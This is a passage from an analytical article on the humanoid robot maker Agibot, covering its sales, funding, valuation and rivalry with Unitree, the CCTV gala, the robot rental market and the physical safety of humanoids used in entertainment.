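The X series, which opened Agibot Night and which Agibot sells for entertainment, education and research, made up 63 per cent of the increase. The figures don't distinguish X2s that dance from those in university laboratories, but they suggest that factories were not the company's main customers that winter. They are weaker evidence of the show's effect, since Agibot must have ordered the parts for many of these robots before 8 February.

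Agibot's chief executive, Deng Taihua, expects this part of the market to slow down. At the April partner conference, he said that research, education and entertainment had driven the industry's first wave of growth, which was now close to its limit. He attributed this to the small size of the research market, so he may be more hopeful about shows. He was also introducing a range of factory and service products, so he had an incentive to present them as the industry's future.

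### What investors are paying for

Agibot's revenue was about 300,000 yuan in 2023 and over 60 million in 2024. It rose to 1.05 billion in 2025 and approached 2 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *AGIBOT Completes New Funding Round Worth Billions of Yuan* (2026). Output has been steadier than revenue. Agibot produced its 10,000th robot on 28 March, its 15,000th on 28 June, as Gasgoo's *AgiBot's 15,000th Embodied Robot Officially Rolls Off Production Line* (2026) reported, and its 20,000th on 24 September. That is about 55 robots a day in both periods.

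Agibot and its rival Unitree each say they shipped the most humanoids in 2025. Omdia put Agibot first with 5,168 and Unitree second with 4,200. AI科技銳評's *智元,想跟宇樹爭第一* (2026) reports that Unitree objected in January, saying it had shipped about 5,500 and asking people not to add different types of robot together.

Unitree's point about robot types is reasonable. The G series rolls on wheels, and it made up 28 per cent of Agibot's first 5,000 robots. If the same share applied to Omdia's figure, Agibot shipped at most about 3,700 humanoids with legs, fewer than Unitree on either count. Omdia's figure is also a little hard to reconcile with Agibot's own milestones. The company made its 1,000th robot in January 2025 and its 5,000th in December, a difference of about 4,000. To ship 5,168 that year, it would have needed a large stock left over from 2024 or very high production in the last few weeks.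 The two companies were close, and which one ranked first depends mostly on whether wheeled robots count as humanoids.

| | Agibot | Unitree |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids shipped in 2025, according to Omdia | 5,168 | 4,200 |
| Humanoids shipped in 2025, according to Unitree | – | About 5,500 |
| Revenue in 2025 | 1.05 billion yuan | Nearly 1.7 billion yuan |
| Revenue in the first half of 2026 | Nearly 2 billion yuan | About 1.15 billion yuan |
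| Share listing | Preparing for Hong Kong | Shanghai, 19 August 2026 |
| CCTV gala in 2026 | No | Yes |

Unitree became the first humanoid maker to list on a mainland Chinese exchange. Its shares opened at 1,100 yuan, 629 per cent above the issue price of about 151 yuan. Within days they had fallen far below that peak, though they were still high. Tian Lihui, a finance professor at Nankai University, told Xinhua that the listing would move the industry from "narrative-driven hype" to a period in which companies must show profits.

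Agibot's listing has taken longer. In July 2026, *Chinese robot maker AgiBot targets a listing in Hong Kong’s booming market* (Chan, 2026) reported a target valuation of 40 to 50 billion Hong Kong dollars, with Citic, CICC and Morgan Stanley as sponsors. The company has announced only that it has begun preparing to list. At the start of December it closed another private funding round, worth several billion yuan. The Hong Kong exchange usually requires 120 days between such a round and the first day of trading, so without an exemption Agibot cannot list before the end of March 2027.

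The round valued Agibot at more than 60 billion yuan, or roughly 9 billion dollars, according to TechNode's *AgiBot reportedly raises billions of yuan at valuation above $9 billion* (2026). As of April, its most recent valuation was 15 billion yuan. Revenue growth, rather than publicity, explains most of this fourfold rise. The April figure was about 14 times the company's 2025 revenue. If the second half of 2026 brings in as much as the first, the December figure is about 15 times 2026 revenue. Investors seem to be paying about the same price for each yuan of sales as before.

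Investors are still nervous about where the sales come from. AI科技銳評 describes investors who take the valuations of AI model companies and multiply them by a discount factor, because nobody is sure who will need humanoid robots in large numbers. One early-stage investor said that factor could fall to zero if the industry found no real uses in 2026. An investor like that will probably value a factory order more highly than a month of sold-out shows, even if both bring in the same money. That may be another reason Qingtianzu now talks about productivity.

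### Officials and the CCTV gala

The Chinese state regulates, invests in and buys from the robotics industry, and its leaders also watch New Year television. The CCTV gala drew 79 per cent of live television viewing in China in 2025, according to Reuters' *China's Spring Festival Gala features humanoid robots*. For decades its producers have used it to present national technology projects, including the space programme.

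Unitree's humanoids twirled handkerchiefs at the 2025 gala. Soon afterwards the company's founder, Wang Xingxing, attended a symposium with Xi Jinping, the first of its kind since 2018. Xi met the founders of five robotics start-ups within about a year, compared with four entrepreneurs from each of the far larger electric vehicle and semiconductor industries.

A company's dance on CCTV and its meeting with the president could both have followed from existing government policy, rather than the dance leading to the meeting. "Embodied intelligence" entered the government's annual work report for the first time in 2025, and CCTV chooses its acts with national priorities in mind. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst in Beijing, described a more modest effect of the dancing to Reuters. He called humanoids the "most 'legible' form factor for the public and officials". Officials who can't judge a gearbox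 can still see that a robot is doing a backflip. Zhao also said that attention becomes a resource when a market is young.

Robots had a much larger role in the gala of 16 February 2026. Four companies took part, and humanoids featured in each of the first three sketches. In the longest act, more than a dozen Unitree robots fought with swords, poles and nunchucks close to child performers. One sequence imitated drunken boxing, a kung fu style with many wobbles and backward falls, so the robots had to go down and get up again. Four Noetix robots played in a comedy skit with human actors, and MagicLab's robots danced to a song called "We Are Made in China".

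By staying out, Agibot gave up the chance to appear before an audience that China Daily put at 677 million, far more than its own show can have reached. It reportedly wanted to concentrate its spending on research and development, but it did not answer when Reuters asked about this. It may also have preferred its own show because it had an hour there instead of a few minutes, shared the stage with no rival manufacturer and could advertise robot rentals. Another possible reason is that Agibot needed an introduction less than Unitree had a year earlier, because it had already demonstrated two robots to Xi in April 2025.

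Missing the gala does not seem to have hurt Agibot's standing with the government. The National AI Fund, a state fund, joined the company's funding round in December 2026. By then Agibot could cite 20,000 robots, which probably mattered more than either show.

### What followed the show and what it caused

Agibot's sales, valuation and output were already rising before the gala on 8 February, and they continued to rise afterwards. Its revenue grew about seventeenfold between 2024 and 2025. Qingtianzu raised its first funding in January 2026, and before the gala, Reuters had reported Agibot's plan to list in Hong Kong.

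Unitree's robots performed on television for 677 million people, and the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 was 49 per cent higher than a year earlier. Agibot, which did not take part in that broadcast, earned nearly twice as much in those six months as in the whole of 2025. The comparison is rough because the two companies sell different products and Agibot was growing from a much smaller base, but it suggests that other causes were larger than any effect of the galas.

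Agibot Night clearly gave the company a production to take to Guiyang and Malaysia, and the rental offer was made during the broadcast. The show's role in the Chimelong agreement is less clear. The two companies signed it on 23 August, more than six months after the show, and Agibot's robots had appeared at many other events in between. Neither company seems to have said that the show played a part, though an hour-long variety show is an obvious advertisement to a theme park operator.

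Qingtianzu could answer part of the question by publishing its weekly bookings from January to March. Demand for entertainers rises around the Lunar New Year anyway, so readers would need to compare those figures with other rental platforms' bookings in the same weeks. If Qingtianzu's bookings rose sharply after 8 February and its competitors' did not, the show probably caused the increase.

### When the novelty wears off

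Zhang Yi, iiMedia's chief executive and chief analyst, thinks rental demand still comes mostly from curiosity. He told 每经网 that bookings are concentrated in commercial performances and exhibitions, and that regular demand has not yet developed. iiMedia also forecasts a tenfold rise in the market. The two views are compatible because a market of people trying something once can grow very quickly until most of them have tried it.

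Total bookings are therefore a poor guide to how long the business will last. Suppose 1,000 new customers hire a robot each month, and 30 per cent of them hire one again a month later but never a third time. The rental company gets 1,300 bookings a month and looks healthy. Once new customers stop coming, it gets 300 bookings the next month and then none. If the 30 per cent came back every month instead, the company would build a base of regular customers that could outlast the craze. Neither Qingtianzu nor iiMedia seems to have published a repeat-booking rate.

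New acts can delay the problem, as they do for a circus, but they get expensive as they grow. In February a group dance by X2s was enough for an opening number, and by October it took 110 full-size humanoids to set a record. Characters and stories may last longer, and Chimelong seems to be trying that. According to Le Fil Robotique, its robots have voices, costumes and personalities that match the park's own characters. Children go back to see a character they like, even if its act hasn't changed much.

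### Cheaper robots

More companies are entering the robot rental business, which should push rental prices down. The online retailer JD.com began renting out robots early in 2026, and Elon Musk has said that Tesla will "probably" lease its Optimus humanoid.

Agibot's own prices do not seem to have collapsed. It made nearly 10,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and took in nearly 2 billion yuan, or roughly 200,000 yuan per humanoid. Its 2025 revenue divided by Omdia's shipment figure gives almost the same result. The real average price of a humanoid is lower, because the revenue also includes robot dogs, cleaning robots and other products. A change in the mix of products sold could also hide a fall in the price of one model.

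If robots became cheaper, a theatre planning a show with 100 humanoids would save millions of yuan. A rental company with 1,000 older robots would be worse off, because a competitor could buy newer ones for less and undercut it. If prices fell far enough, a school or shopping centre might buy an X2 instead of renting one, and the robots would be less of a spectacle once every shopping centre had one.

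### Robots close to the public

An accident in front of an audience could do more damage to the business than falling rents. A fall like the one in which Unitree's H2-X lost part of a leg in October 2026 would be dangerous in a crowd, not just embarrassing as it is on an empty stage. If a 55-kilogram A3 falls and its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 430 joules (55 × 9.81 × 0.8), as much as a 10-kilogram suitcase dropped from more than 4 metres.

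Reuters reported no accident when children stood close to robots with weapons in the CCTV gala, but the robots followed a fixed routine and the children had presumably rehearsed where to stand. Theme park visitors, who have had no rehearsal, walk up to robots from behind, lean in for a photograph and let toddlers run ahead.

Faults that are rare in one robot also become regular in a large fleet. If each of Chimelong's 300 robots fell once in every 1,000 working days, the park would have about two falls a week. Most would hurt nobody, but the staff would need a routine for handling them, and an insurer would want to know how many happened within reach of a visitor.

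Safety standards do not fit robot entertainment very well. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482 was written for personal care robots, such as machines that fetch things or help people walk. Neither closely matches the use of a humanoid that does flying kicks in a theatre and then poses with the audience.

An emergency stop that cuts the power usually makes a robot arm bolted to a factory floor safe, but it makes a humanoid on two legs collapse, possibly onto the person who was in danger. The robot could crouch before it switches off, but that takes time and may not work if the fault is in a leg.

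Theatres can avoid most of this by leaving several metres of empty stage between the robots and the front row, but theme park visitors come to play table tennis with the robots and have their pictures taken beside them. Chimelong's robots therefore have to be much safer than those in a touring show, or the park has to use smaller, slower or wheeled machines for the jobs near visitors.
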